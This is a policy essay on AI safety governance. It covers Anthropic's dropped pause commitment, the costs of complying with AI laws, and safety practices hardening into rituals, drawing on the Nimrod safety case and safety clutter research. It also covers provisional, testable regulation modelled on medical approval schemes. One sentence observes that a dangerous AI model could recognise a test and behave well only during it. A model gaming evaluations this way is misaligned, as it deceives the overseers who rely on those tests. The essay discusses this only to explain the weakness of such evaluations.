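Anthropic dropped its pause commitment mainly because it considers its lead important to safety. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the cautious company would lose its ability to do safety research. On this view, a company that pauses gives up whatever it could have done for safety later by staying at the frontier.

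This might be true, but almost any developer could say it. Each can believe it is more responsible than its rivals, and nobody outside can measure how much safety its lead will produce. The argument also has no obvious limit, since a bigger danger makes it seem more important that the responsible company stays ahead. Karnofsky does list some limits. If Anthropic went ahead with a high-risk system, it would have to publicly explain its reasoning and describe its efforts to warn people and encourage regulation. He also says he would favour a unilateral pause in some circumstances, though he doesn't think anyone can define them well enough in advance to make a promise.

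### What the critics think Anthropic lost

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but became more positive after studying it. They point out that the old policy, from its second version on, already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to reach a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. Instead of starting with strong future safeguards that it could weaken if competitors lagged, Anthropic now starts with weaker future safeguards that it will strengthen if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. The change didn't lower any safeguards already in place.

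They think Anthropic had three options when it couldn't meet its own standard. It could have paused and fallen behind, kept the commitment and used the escape clause, or dropped the commitment openly. Using the escape clause would have given it a reason to understate the extra risk. They prefer the last option because they think honesty about constraints is better than a promise nobody will keep. But they expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

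They also suggest promises that would require Anthropic to give up little, such as committing a minimum number of staff or amount of money to its safety goals. A staffing minimum would be particularly useful because managers couldn't take people from those goals whenever a new practice or a product launch needed them.

Zvi Mowshowitz is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He agrees that pausing just because an old document said so would make no sense, and he credits Anthropic with admitting the change before it had to break the rule. But he says that people relied on the promise. He quotes Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic has made its future promises less credible and coordination between companies and governments harder.

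He also expects the company to invest less in getting its safeguards ready now that it no longer has to pause when they aren't. Karnofsky replies that a public goal with the leadership's support was enough to make people work on the safeguards, because falling short would be embarrassing and would affect performance reviews. He says the pause requirement was never what motivated them. He argues that goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable, as the jailbreak goal turned out to be.

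The jailbreak project can't settle this disagreement, because it had both an achievable goal and the threat of a pause. The results of the new policy's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of nonbinding goals, are a better test. Anthropic achieved two of the goals by early April 2026, but one was only to launch some research projects and the other was to finish an internal report.

For a third, harder goal, Anthropic promised to develop its own method of finding jailbreaks by 1 January 2027. The method had to match or beat everything that outsiders found through Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays people to report jailbreaks. Anthropic had only moderate confidence that it would succeed. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that it achieved the goal on 6 October 2026. This is some evidence that a soft goal can produce real work. The evidence is limited because Anthropic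 chose the goal and judged the result, and staff might have done the same work under the old policy.

### What happened after February 2026

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. Version 3.1 clarified that the company could pause whenever it saw fit. Version 3.2 allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, to request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 changed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. In version 3.4, Anthropic still says it can't commit alone to the safeguards it recommends for the whole industry, so the old pause commitment hasn't returned.

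In November, Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, while it improved security and other safeguards. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, which he called substantial in an industry where leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period and gave up something important by doing so. Six weeks may or may not be long enough to count, but the delay shows that Anthropic had not given up every restraint.

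Karnofsky also predicted that risk assessments would become more honest once a bad result no longer triggered drastic consequences. One news report fits this. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a short item from a Swedish news site, relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic activated part of its safety policy shortly before it sold shares to the public, an awkward time to draw attention to the dangers of its models. One case can't show that the softer rules caused this, and the law may have required the company to tell investors about such risks anyway.

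### What it costs to comply with the law

Some of the paperwork for California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice takes Anthropic little extra work. Williams and Freund note that the risk reports it publishes every three to six months appear broadly consistent with both.

Anthropic answers its legal duties in separate documents, including one called the Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic says this keeps its voluntary policy focused on the most serious risks. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, describes the result as one submission for the law and another "for real". Calvin complains that the compliance framework is weaker and has no binding rules on how Anthropic uses models internally. If the critics are right, staff spend time on a second document that adds little to safety.

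Legislators most need to know how many hours a rule takes and whose hours they are, which a cost estimate in dollars would not show. A lawyer who spends 500 hours on a report probably takes no time away from safety work, but 500 hours from the people who test models for dangerous abilities could delay a round of tests.

Suppose five safety staff spend three weeks on each of four reports a year. That is 60 weeks of work, slightly more than one full-time job. In the example with 200 staff, an average job reduces risk by about 0.05 points, so the reports would be worthwhile even if they reduced risk only slightly. If the real burden is similar, the claim that process rules are light is correct for written reports.

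Audits and embedded evaluators are likely to take more time, because staff have to explain things to outsiders. Mowshowitz thinks that developers have given evaluators less access than employees partly because protecting their intellectual property makes full access expensive and annoying. Someone has to decide what the evaluators may see and check what they want to publish. If the company leaves this to its lawyers, the safety team loses little time, but the lawyers may be more inclined to refuse.

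### What a rich company can't buy quickly

The biggest developers earn tens of billions of dollars a year, so worrying about 30 people may seem strange. According to Calvin's list, Anthropic has also made deals for $500 billion worth of computing power. A company that can afford this can hire 30 more people to prepare for audits instead of using its safety staff.

This is a good reply to any company that objects to the resources a practice requires. It works best for jobs that newcomers can learn, such as collecting documents or keeping incident records, and less well when a practice needs senior people, rare expertise or time before a release.

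The November delay is an example. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees, mostly from teams that train and run its models, to work on security, monitoring and related projects. It then began to move more than 100 others, including some of its senior technical leaders. This enlarged its safety effort considerably but took experienced people off other work. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the delay helped to free them.

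The opportunity cost of a practice therefore depends on where its staff come from. If a law makes a company move 30 people to audit work who would otherwise have kept developing products, the opportunity cost is close to zero. If the company would have moved them to safety work anyway, the opportunity cost is the other safety work they would have done. If it assigns the audit to its existing safety team, the opportunity cost is the full 1.5 points in the example. A government can't easily control where the staff come from, but it can ask a company to report how many people work on safety before and after a rule takes effect.

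An unproven practice can take up executives' attention, which is hard to expand. A chief executive can hire a deputy to read incident reports, but the deputy may not have the authority to delay a release. If leaders have time for only a few safety questions in the week before a launch, reviewing a routine form may cause them to miss an important warning.

Outside experts are scarce as well. Anthropic has argued that wider external review of its risk reports isn't yet feasible, because no well-established organisations do this work. Williams and Freund answer that the company could help create such organisations, for instance by promising to be a customer. Until more exist, every developer that adopts embedded evaluators or audits will draw on the same small group of people, so a useless practice at one company could take evaluators away from a useful one at another.

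Spending more money gives a developer more time only if it also accepts a later release, which puts it at a disadvantage to competitors. At the end of November Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors, although he recommended 60 to 90 days for the industry. A legally required waiting period for all developers would remove much of the competitive disadvantage that keeps Anthropic's own wait short. It would also give safety teams at every developer more time, so they could carry out an unproven practice while giving up less of their other work.

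## How do unproven practices turn into rituals that are hard to drop?

When a developer assigns people to an unproven practice, they may still be working on it years later, even if it has never prevented anything. By then it has become a ritual, which people keep up for its form even though it has lost its link to safety or never had one. Accidents are too rare to reveal that a practice is useless, and whoever drops it risks being blamed for the next accident. Many rituals only waste time, but some also lead people to believe that a danger is under control, which can be worse than having no practice.

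### Why nobody notices

A company usually finds out within days that a machine it bought is faulty, but a useless safety practice is harder to detect because the company would probably see no disaster either way. Suppose a manager thinks a new practice is equally likely to halve a 1% yearly risk of disaster or to do nothing. The chance of ten years without a disaster is about 95% if the practice works and 90% if it doesn't. After ten such years, she should be about 51% confident that it works, up from 50%, though many people would treat those years as proof.

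Even an accident may not lead a company to drop an unproven practice, because people can conclude that staff were careless with it or that the company needs more rules. *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026), from the Australian professional body AIHS, reports that after a serious incident, construction firms often applied a new rule far beyond the situation that had prompted it and then found it difficult to remove. One safety coordinator described a generic, outdated policy that was still in force although it no longer matched what anyone did.

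### Copying a respectable company

Other organisations may copy a practice before anyone knows whether it works. In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often adopt formal procedures because regulators, customers and the public expect a respectable organisation to have them. The procedures protect the organisation's reputation whether or not they improve its work, and staff may carry on much as before. In 1983 Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell gave three reasons why organisations in the same field grow alike. Governments and powerful customers press them to conform, managers who don't know what works imitate organisations they admire, and professionals with the same training take the same ideas from job to job.

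Frontier developers face all of these pressures. Imitation is perhaps the most misleading, because it makes agreement look like evidence that a practice works. If eleven companies write safety frameworks because a twelfth has one, the twelve frameworks reflect only one company's judgement that a framework is useful.

The idea of a safety case has spread partly in this way. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) discusses two influential papers, by Clymer and colleagues and by Buhl and colleagues, that justify safety cases for frontier AI by pointing to their use in other industries. The *International AI Safety Report* then used both papers to define the term. Anthropic and Google DeepMind put safety cases into their frameworks, and researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute wrote sketches and templates.

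But AI safety cases differ from the original kind. In industries such as aerospace, engineers start a safety case when they start developing a system and update it until the system goes out of service. Most AI safety cases argue only that a finished model is safe to release because tests found no dangerous ability. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, not simply because it didn't crash in tests. If AI developers leave out most of the original method, its record in other industries is no longer a reason to trust their safety cases.

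Feakins and colleagues work in the field whose methods they defend. An AI researcher could reply that nobody can yet design a model's abilities the way engineers design an engine, so tests of the finished model are the best evidence available. Feakins and colleagues credit the AI research with rigorous testing but warn that it could slide into "paper safety", in which people write a document to confirm what they already believe.

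### Checking what can be checked

An inspector can check whether a company has a signed form for every hazard more easily than whether the company is safe. Michael Power, an accounting scholar, argued in his 1990s book *The Audit Society* that organisations respond by arranging their work to produce things that auditors can check. Kroll and colleagues cite him on the related problem of people starting to do risk management as an end in itself, without reducing any risk. They call much of the auditing and documentation of AI models "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals". That may be too harsh, since an unvalidated practice could still work.

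British railways had a similar problem. Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash of 1999, heard from a former railway inspector that auditors tended to follow paper trails instead of checking what happened in practice. They compared a railway's conduct with its accepted safety case and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was any good. Haddon-Cave (2017) quotes this evidence in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* because he found the same fault in the British armed forces a few years later.

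### Blame and money

Suppose a manager wants to drop a useless safety practice at a company with a 1% yearly risk of disaster. The chance of a disaster within five years is about 5%, whether or not she drops it. If one happens, investigators will find that she removed a safety measure, and she will struggle to prove that this made no difference. If nothing happens, few people will thank her for the hours she saved. It is therefore safer for her to keep the practice, even if the company would be better off without it.

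Adding a practice is much easier than dropping one. Shire, a researcher quoted in myosh's *How organisations accumulate safety clutter and how to reduce it*, reports that none of the organisations studied demanded evidence before adding a safety activity. Even deliberate attempts to simplify were likely to add clutter by producing rules that covered too much. myosh sells safety-management products, so it may have its own reasons to publicise the problem.

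If a practice lasts long enough, some people also come to earn a living from it. Haddon-Cave says that consultants wrote enormous safety cases for military equipment, partly to justify their invoices and partly to give the documents a "thud factor". Some of the consultants had never seen the type of aircraft they were writing about. But an auditor may sincerely believe in audits, and legislators will probably ask auditors for advice when deciding whether to keep audits.

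### Safety work and the safety of work

Drew Rae, of Griffith University, studies the myths, rituals and bad habits of safety management through observation and field experiments, according to Safety Labs by Slice's *How to reduce safety clutter*. He and David Provan distinguish safety work from the safety of work. Safety work is what an organisation does to manage safety, such as audits, training and risk assessments. The safety of work is how well people are protected while doing their jobs. A company can do more safety work every year without making anybody's job safer.

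Rae and Provan divide safety work into four kinds, which are easy to find at an AI developer:

- Social safety: people affirm that they value safety, as when a chief executive opens a meeting with a story about an accident.
- Demonstrated safety: the company shows outsiders that it is safe, for example by publishing a safety framework.
- Administrative safety: the company makes rules and follows them, such as requiring three signatures before a release.
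- Physical safety: the company changes the working environment, for example by cutting a test agent off from the internet.

Only physical safety changes the danger directly. The other kinds help if they lead somebody to change what happens. A critic argues in the blog post *Smoke Screen Safety* that safety means helping people to tackle risk, and so is none of these things. That may be a better ideal, but Rae and Provan can still be right about what organisations do.

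Rae and colleagues introduced the term "safety clutter" in 2018. In *What is safety clutter, really?*, Lingard explains that it means the procedures, documents, roles and activities that build up in the name of safety but do nothing to make operational work safer. She adds that construction companies are reluctant to cut back their safety systems despite concerns that they are bloated.

GetPodcast's *What is safety clutter?*, the notes to an episode of Rae's podcast, lists several ways clutter arises. One is duplication, as when a developer has to report the same incident to several states on different forms. Another is generalisation, which would happen if a developer wrote a rule for agents with internet access and then applied it to every internal tool. A third is overspecification, or requiring more detail than the task needs. Rae says that if two activities do the same job, at least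 one is unnecessary, but this is too simple for safeguards that sometimes fail, because a second safeguard may catch what the first missed.

The AIHS report describes two kinds of pure clutter in construction. Some practices were obsolete, and others rested on assumptions that the evidence didn't support, such as the belief that a firm's total recorded injury rate shows how likely it is to have a serious injury. A site with few minor injuries can still be close to a fatal collapse.

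This research gives better evidence that clutter exists than that any particular activity is clutter. The podcast gives three tests: whether the activity contributes to safety, whether people have confidence in it, and whether they agree about it. The last two depend on opinion, and staff may think a form is pointless only because the accident it prevents hasn't happened. The first is hard to apply because, when no accident has happened, it's hard to tell whether the activity prevented one. RMIT, an Australian university, reports the safety researcher Sidney Dekker's argument that procedures have multiplied in many settings without a corresponding improvement in safety. That is consistent with widespread clutter, but it doesn't show which procedures to remove.

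### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance plane caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Much of *The Nimrod Review* (2009), by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, is about the aircraft's safety case, a document that should have prevented the accident.

Investigators could recover little of the wreckage, but they agreed that fuel had probably got into a compartment at the bottom of the fuselage and ignited on a pipe carrying very hot air. Haddon-Cave thought the fuel had most likely overflowed from a tank during refuelling and run back along the outside of the plane. He considered a leak from a fuel coupling the next most likely source. The danger came from design changes made around 1969, 1979 and 1989, and it's quite possible that nothing on the aircraft broke that day.

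Military rules had required a safety case since 2002. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, wrote the first two parts, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence finished it. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

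The British military's manual on safety cases, *MASSC Issue 3*, compares what the safety case stated with the real aircraft:

| In the safety case | On the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A system to detect and put out fires protected the compartment | The compartment had neither |
| The hot-air pipe was in use only while the engines started | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight, to supply extra air conditioning |
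| Insulation kept the surface of the pipework cooler | The insulation had gaps, was in poor condition in places and was missing in others |
| A leak from a fuel coupling was "improbable", at one in a million flying hours | There were 30 such leaks in 1988, and about one a fortnight by 2006 |

The writers also missed a valve that could let fuel overflow during refuelling, although crews had seen this happen. A mechanic or a pilot could probably have corrected most of these errors in an afternoon. But hardly anyone at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, knew the safety case existed.

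The documents listed the fire risk as hazard H73. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, which reproduces the review's summary, describes how the people responsible failed to deal with it. BAE left 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, and H73 was both. At the handover meetings in 2004, BAE deliberately didn't tell its customer how much was unfinished. The ministry's project team had given the job to a relatively junior person and didn't read the reports carefully. It then rated H73 "Tolerable". QinetiQ approved BAE's work without having read any of the reports. According to Army Technology, the leader of the project team later said the risk of an explosion should have had a higher rating, which would have led to further action.

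Three organisations were involved, and each could assume that another had checked. They also believed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The people writing the safety case therefore looked for documents showing that the plane was safe, rather than for reasons it might not be. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* relays the review's reply that someone who looked only at past accidents could also have called the space shuttle Challenger safe the day before it exploded.

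The ministry was also distracted by cost cutting. Its logistics organisation was trying to cut costs by 20% in five years and had more than 900 savings initiatives under way. In November 2004 a hot-air pipe ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. The project team had four months of work left on the safety case, but nobody considered what the rupture meant for it.

Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have saved the aircraft. This is plausible because the fault was already listed as a hazard, though someone would still have had to pay for a repair. More broadly, he argued that military safety cases had become "positively dangerous" because they made people feel secure.

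The government accepted 80 of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations, according to UK MAA's *5 Years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014). One of the four it rejected would have renamed safety cases "risk cases", to make clear that their purpose was to manage risk and not to assume safety. Safety cases remained in use, as Haddon-Cave had wanted. He thought they were invaluable if they were short and the people who flew and repaired the aircraft helped to write them. The continued use of safety cases may show that the ministry learned from its mistake, or that the practice had become too established to drop. The accident isn't enough evidence to tell which, because it shows how badly one safety case failed and not how many accidents good ones have prevented.

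### When a practice is worse than none

The Nimrod safety case wasted money, and it also gave false assurance, which is confidence in safety without any real improvement. False assurance can increase the risk. Suppose a developer's existing precautions cut the yearly risk of a disaster from 2% to 1%, and the developer then adds an audit that achieves nothing. If everyone keeps up the other precautions, the risk stays at 1% and the company has lost some money and staff time. If managers trust the clean report and let a quarter of their other protection lapse, the risk rises to 1.25%. In the earlier formula, *r*, the share of the risk that the practice removes, is then −25%.

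Even an audit that works could do harm in this way. If it removed a tenth of the remaining risk but managers still relaxed by a quarter, the risk would be about 1.13%, higher than before the audit. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a government has to watch what a company stops doing after an audit as well as what the audit finds.

It's hard to tell whether false assurance made the Nimrod accident more likely. The fault was there before the safety case, so the aircraft might have caught fire without one. But the military's manual points out that listing a nonexistent fire-suppression system could have discouraged further thought about fire. If that entry had been blank, an engineer might have inspected the compartment.

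Rae and a colleague, Rob Alexander, use the term probative blindness for safety activities that make people more confident without revealing much about the real danger. One way to recognise such an activity is to ask what it would have produced if the system had been dangerous. If an auditor gives a clean report to 95% of safe companies and 90% of dangerous ones, a clean report is very weak evidence that a company is safe. The Nimrod's safety case would probably have looked much the same whether or not the aircraft had a fatal flaw, because its writers had assumed it was safe. A test that an AI model can recognise as a test has the same weakness, because a dangerous model could behave well just for the test.

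Official approval makes false assurance more convincing. The London Review of Books article compares the Nimrod case with that of a butcher whose false food-safety plan inspectors accepted. An inspector who accepts a bad plan can do more harm than one who never visits, because customers and other officials may rely on the approval.

### In defence of rituals

Some practices that seem pointless may be useful. Surgical teams that use the WHO checklist introduce themselves by name before an operation. This tells them little about the patient, but a nurse who has already spoken may find it easier to speak up when something goes wrong. Similarly, a monthly incident meeting at an AI developer may help even if there are no incidents to discuss for a year, because it can ensure that the security team knows whom to call if one happens at night.

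Writing a document can also teach people something even if nobody reads it. Lord Cullen heard at the Ladbroke Grove inquiry that employees who help write a safety case are more committed to its arguments, and some railway executives were surprised by how valuable their staff's contributions were. This is a good reason for developers to have their own engineers write safety cases, but it doesn't justify a ritual in which consultants write them.

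Kroll and colleagues give another reason for caution about cutting procedures. They say that organisations undervalue maintenance, including the discipline of following procedures that seem unnecessary, and that neglecting it can lead to a slow "drift towards failure". Staff may skip a check because nothing has gone wrong, and after skipping it safely a few times they come to see this as normal. A clean record shows neither that a practice works nor that it is useless. Someone who scraps a check after ten years without an incident may be making the same mistake as the people who thought the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years.

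But a ritual can also teach bad habits. People who sign a form every week without reading it may sign the important one without reading it too. The defence of a ritual is strongest when it rests on a claim the company can check, for instance by holding an unannounced drill to see whether the security team knows whom to call. In WorkSafe Queensland's *Safety clutter and what to do about it*, a speaker advises employers to stay uncertain about what their safety work achieves and to see for themselves how people use it.

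### Early signs in the AI laws

The American laws are too new to be locked in, that is, kept because they are hard to drop, whatever their effect. Congress might also override some of them, as Anthropic's draft bill would. But a few of their requirements already have features that make a practice hard to remove.

The duty to publish a safety framework is probably the hardest to drop, because several governments impose it. If California decided that frameworks were useless and repealed its rule, developers would still have to write them for the other governments. Companies are also building routines around the requirement. Anthropic, for example, has a separate compliance document, which could be the start of clutter by duplication.

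The yearly audit in Illinois isn't entrenched yet, because it doesn't start until 2028, but people will have the strongest incentives to keep it. The law will guarantee customers for a new profession, and an official who later proposed abolishing the audit could expect to be blamed for the next incident. The audit could also become the kind of compliance check that the railway inspector criticised, because the auditor mainly checks whether a company follows its own framework, although the duty to examine internal controls reduces this risk.

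Incident reporting is less likely to become a ritual if officials use the reports, because a regulator who asks follow-up questions gives companies a reason to file good reports. A growing number of unanswered reports would be the early warning sign. Because the states set different deadlines, developers may also keep several reporting procedures where one would do, which would be wasteful but wouldn't create much false assurance.

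A company can also drop a practice because it would block something the company wants to do. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment when keeping it might soon have meant stopping development for years. Managers have a much stronger reason to fight a rule that could stop a release and cost billions than one that produces a document at little cost. Over time, the practices that survive may therefore be the ones that never stop a release or pause development.

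The new laws could make this worse because they require developers to have a framework but let them decide much of its content. A company could publish one every year and pass every audit while weakening its promises.

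## How can a practice be adopted so that it can be tested and withdrawn?

A government can adopt a safety practice provisionally, before there is proof that it works, by requiring it for a limited time, measuring its effects and deciding beforehand what result would end it. Medicine has used versions of this approach for decades with promising but unproven treatments. It has worked best when the test started at the same time as the treatment and somebody was willing to withdraw a treatment that failed. Without those conditions, treatments have stayed provisional for ten years or more.

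### Paying for a treatment while studying it

Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the health service on which treatments are worth their cost. It can approve a treatment, reject it or recommend it as part of a research programme. *When does NICE recommend the use of health technologies* (Longworth, Youn and colleagues, 2013) examines this third option, and *A Comprehensive Algorithm for Approval of Health Technologies* (Claxton, Palmer and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two versions of it. Under "only in research", patients can have the treatment only if they join a suitable study, and under "approval with research", everyone can have it while the study goes on.

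The stricter version is useful because approving a drug can prevent the research on it. Once any patient can get the drug, few will volunteer for a trial that might give them a placebo, doctors may consider such a trial unethical, and the manufacturer has less reason to pay for one. So a health service has to weigh today's patients, who may benefit from early access, against future patients, who would benefit from knowing whether the drug works. But if nobody organises a study, "only in research" amounts to a rejection.

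Medicare, the public health insurer for older Americans, pays for some treatments only if patients take part in an approved study or register, a policy it calls coverage with evidence development. In 2011 it agreed to pay for home oxygen for cluster headaches on this condition. Nobody set up a study, partly because no company stood to make much money from the results, and Medicare ended the arrangement after ten years.

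Zeitler, Gilstrap and colleagues (2022), in *Coverage With Evidence Development*, counted 27 of these programmes between 2005 and 2022. Medicare had lifted the research requirement for four of them, after 4 to 12 years, and had withdrawn national coverage from two, after 10 and 13 years. The other 21 were still provisional. Four programmes from the first two years had no specified research question.

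One of the four that completed the process covered implanted defibrillators, which shock a failing heart back into rhythm. The manufacturers had a reason to support a patient register because they wanted access to a large new market, and the register ran for more than 12 years. But hospitals had to collect the data separately from their normal work, which gave them a strong reason to stop when Medicare dropped the requirement in 2018. An AI developer could avoid this problem by using records that its software already keeps.

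The policy has produced plenty of research. *Research Derived From Medicare's Coverage With Evidence Development Program* (Janda, Moneer and colleagues, 2025) found 116 approved studies, which had led to 556 publications by July 2023. Only 32 of the studies were complete, though 57 had reported at least some results. Researchers might have done some of this work anyway. Medicare has also been much slower to make final decisions than researchers have been to publish.

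### Drugs that reach patients before the proof

Since 1992 the FDA, America's drug regulator, has offered accelerated approval to some drugs for serious diseases. A company shows that its drug improves a substitute measure, such as tumour size, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. It then has to run a confirmatory trial, usually while patients are already taking the drug.

Many of these trials have run late. *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a report by the US health department's inspector general, counts 278 accelerated approvals by the end of 2021, of which 104 still had unfinished trials. Of those 104, 35 had at least one overdue trial, and four had trials that were between 5 and almost 12 years late. Public insurers spent more than $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on drugs with overdue trials.

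*Timing of Confirmatory Trials for Drugs Granted Accelerated Approval* (Deshmukh, Kesselheim and Rome, 2023) also included trials that had finished after their deadline. Of 100 trials that companies had completed or should have completed by September 2021, 54 were late. The 27 late trials that had eventually met the requirement did so a median of one year after the deadline.

The FDA had converted half of its accelerated approvals to ordinary ones by the end of 2021, in a median of 3.2 years, according to *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021*. Patients got those drugs years earlier than they otherwise would have. But conversion doesn't always mean a drug helps people live longer or better. Axios' *Fast-tracked cancer drugs often fail to prove benefit* (2024) describes a study of 46 cancer approvals with at least five years of follow-up. The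 FDA converted 63% of them, but only 43% had shown an improvement in survival or quality of life. Another 22% had come off the market, and 15% still had trials under way after a median of 6.3 years, according to AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024).

A failed trial doesn't always lead to withdrawal either. *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications* identifies eight uses of drugs, for diseases other than cancer, in which a confirmatory trial failed to show a benefit. Only one came off the market for that reason, more than 11 years after its approval. Three others gained ordinary approval because a different trial succeeded, so the FDA was sometimes right to wait. For cancer drugs, the typical time to withdrawal has fallen from 9.9 years to 3.6.

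Under a law passed at the end of 2022, the FDA can make sure that the confirmatory trial is under way before it approves a drug, and companies must report their progress every six months. But a later report by the inspector general, quoted in Pharmacy Times (2025), says that the confirmatory trial "has been limited in execution".

If the supporters of a safety practice keep postponing its test, regulators should become a little more doubtful about it. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* reports that, among 102 cancer approvals that the FDA later converted to full approval, trials of the most beneficial drugs tended to finish soonest. A company with good results has a strong reason to finish quickly.

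### What a test is worth

Economists call the gain from learning something before making a decision the value of information. As an invented example, suppose a safety practice costs $10 million a year and has a 40% chance of working, in which case it prevents $30 million of harm a year. The government is planning for five years. A test would take one year, cost $3 million and show whether the practice works.

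If the government adopts the practice permanently, the average benefit is $12 million a year and the cost is $10 million, so it gains $2 million a year, or $10 million over five years.

If the government adopts the practice and tests it at the same time, it gains $2 million in the first year but spends $3 million on the test, a net loss of $1 million. There is a 40% chance that the practice works, in which case the government keeps it for four more years and gains $20 million a year, or $80 million. Otherwise it drops the practice and spends nothing more. The later years are therefore worth 40% of $80 million, or $32 million, and the total is $31 million.

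The government might also be able to test the practice before adopting it. It would then spend $3 million, get no benefit in the first year and expect the same $32 million afterwards, for an expected net benefit of $29 million.

The test has a 60% chance of saving the government $40 million, or four years of spending on a practice that doesn't work. That makes it worth $24 million on average, eight times its price. The government should skip it only if it is already more than 92.5% sure that the practice works.

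But dropping a practice also costs money. If it costs *E* million dollars, the government has a 60% chance of paying that amount, so adopting with a test is worth 31 − 0.6*E* million dollars.

| Option (values in $ million) | No exit cost | Exit cost of 10 | Exit cost of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt permanently | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Adopt and test at the same time | 31 | 25 | 7 |
| Test before adopting | 29 | 29 | 29 |

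Once the exit cost exceeds about $3.3 million, testing first is better. If testing first is impossible and the exit cost exceeds $35 million, the government does best to adopt the practice permanently and never find out whether it works. To avoid this, a government should make a practice easy to drop before adopting it. Reducing the exit cost from $35 million to $5 million would be worth $18 million, six times the price of the test.

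A late test is worth much less. If it took three years instead of one, adopting with a test would be worth $19 million, even with no exit cost. If the test never produced a result, the total would be $7 million, less than if the government had adopted the practice permanently and saved the money. A test that wrongly passed half of all useless practices would also reduce the total, from $31 million to $19 million.

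Now suppose the practice has only a 30% chance of working. Adopting it permanently would lose $5 million on average, so a government that could only accept or refuse it should refuse. But adopting it with a test would still gain $20 million, and testing it first would gain $21 million, so the government should test first if it can. Similarly, if a treatment probably isn't worth its cost, Claxton and colleagues would approve it during research only if the research can't be done without approval and is valuable enough to make up for the expected loss.

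Claxton and colleagues also consider money that a health service can't get back. If a hospital buys a machine that should last ten years and the advice changes after three, the rest of its cost is wasted. They conclude that "only in research" can be the right advice even when a treatment looks worthwhile and researchers could still study it after approval. At an AI developer, the equivalent might be software built for one reporting scheme or a long contract with an auditor. Renting the software and signing one-year contracts might cost more per year but still be better value during a trial.

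They add that some uncertainty goes away without research. For example, a study of a drug's value at today's price may not be worth much if the price is about to fall. Similarly, a study of how well evaluators understand this year's models may be out of date by the time its results are published, so it makes more sense to test the parts of a practice that will outlast a model, such as whether managers act on warnings.

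### Practices that need a real company

Developers can test a few safety practices before adopting them. They could give a hazard analysis team the plans of an old system, without saying what later went wrong, and see whether the team predicts the failures. They could also try out a checklist in a mock release.

Most of the others depend on the trust and incentives of a real organisation, which no laboratory can reproduce. Claxton and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in medicine, where rare side effects and the skills doctors gain with practice may become clear only after many patients have had a treatment.

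A government can adopt these practices on trial, adopt them permanently or do nothing. In the example, a trial is the best option if the exit cost is below $35 million. The government could also reduce the cost of the trial by starting with two or three developers.

OpenAI's pilots with outside evaluators already have end dates. To make the pilots tests as well, OpenAI would have to say in advance what it will measure and what result would lead it to extend, change or end the arrangement.

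### End dates and reviews

A sunset clause ends a rule on a fixed date unless lawmakers renew it. This removes one of the main reasons useless practices survive, because no official has to take the blame for abolishing them. People who want to keep the practice have to make a case for it, with evidence if lawmakers have asked for it.

A review clause only requires somebody to look at the rule again. GAO's *National Coverage Determinations Are Generally Timely, but Improvements Are Needed* (2025) reports, for example, that Medicare officials may reconsider or retire national decisions more than ten years old, but don't have to. Citeline's *Medicare Coverage With Evidence Development Mandate Expires After Four Years* describes a stricter proposal, a bill from Senator Richard Burr and four colleagues that would have let Medicare demand more evidence about a breakthrough technology for at most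 four years.

Sunset clauses have drawbacks too. A useful rule might end because a legislature was busy or companies lobbied against it. Companies might also invest little in a practice they expect to end. A rule against releasing a dangerous model shouldn't lapse through neglect, since some releases can't be undone, but it does need a process for changing its details. The California report by Bommasani and colleagues recommends that governments be able to update the thresholds in AI laws, and to replace the measure itself if it stops being useful.

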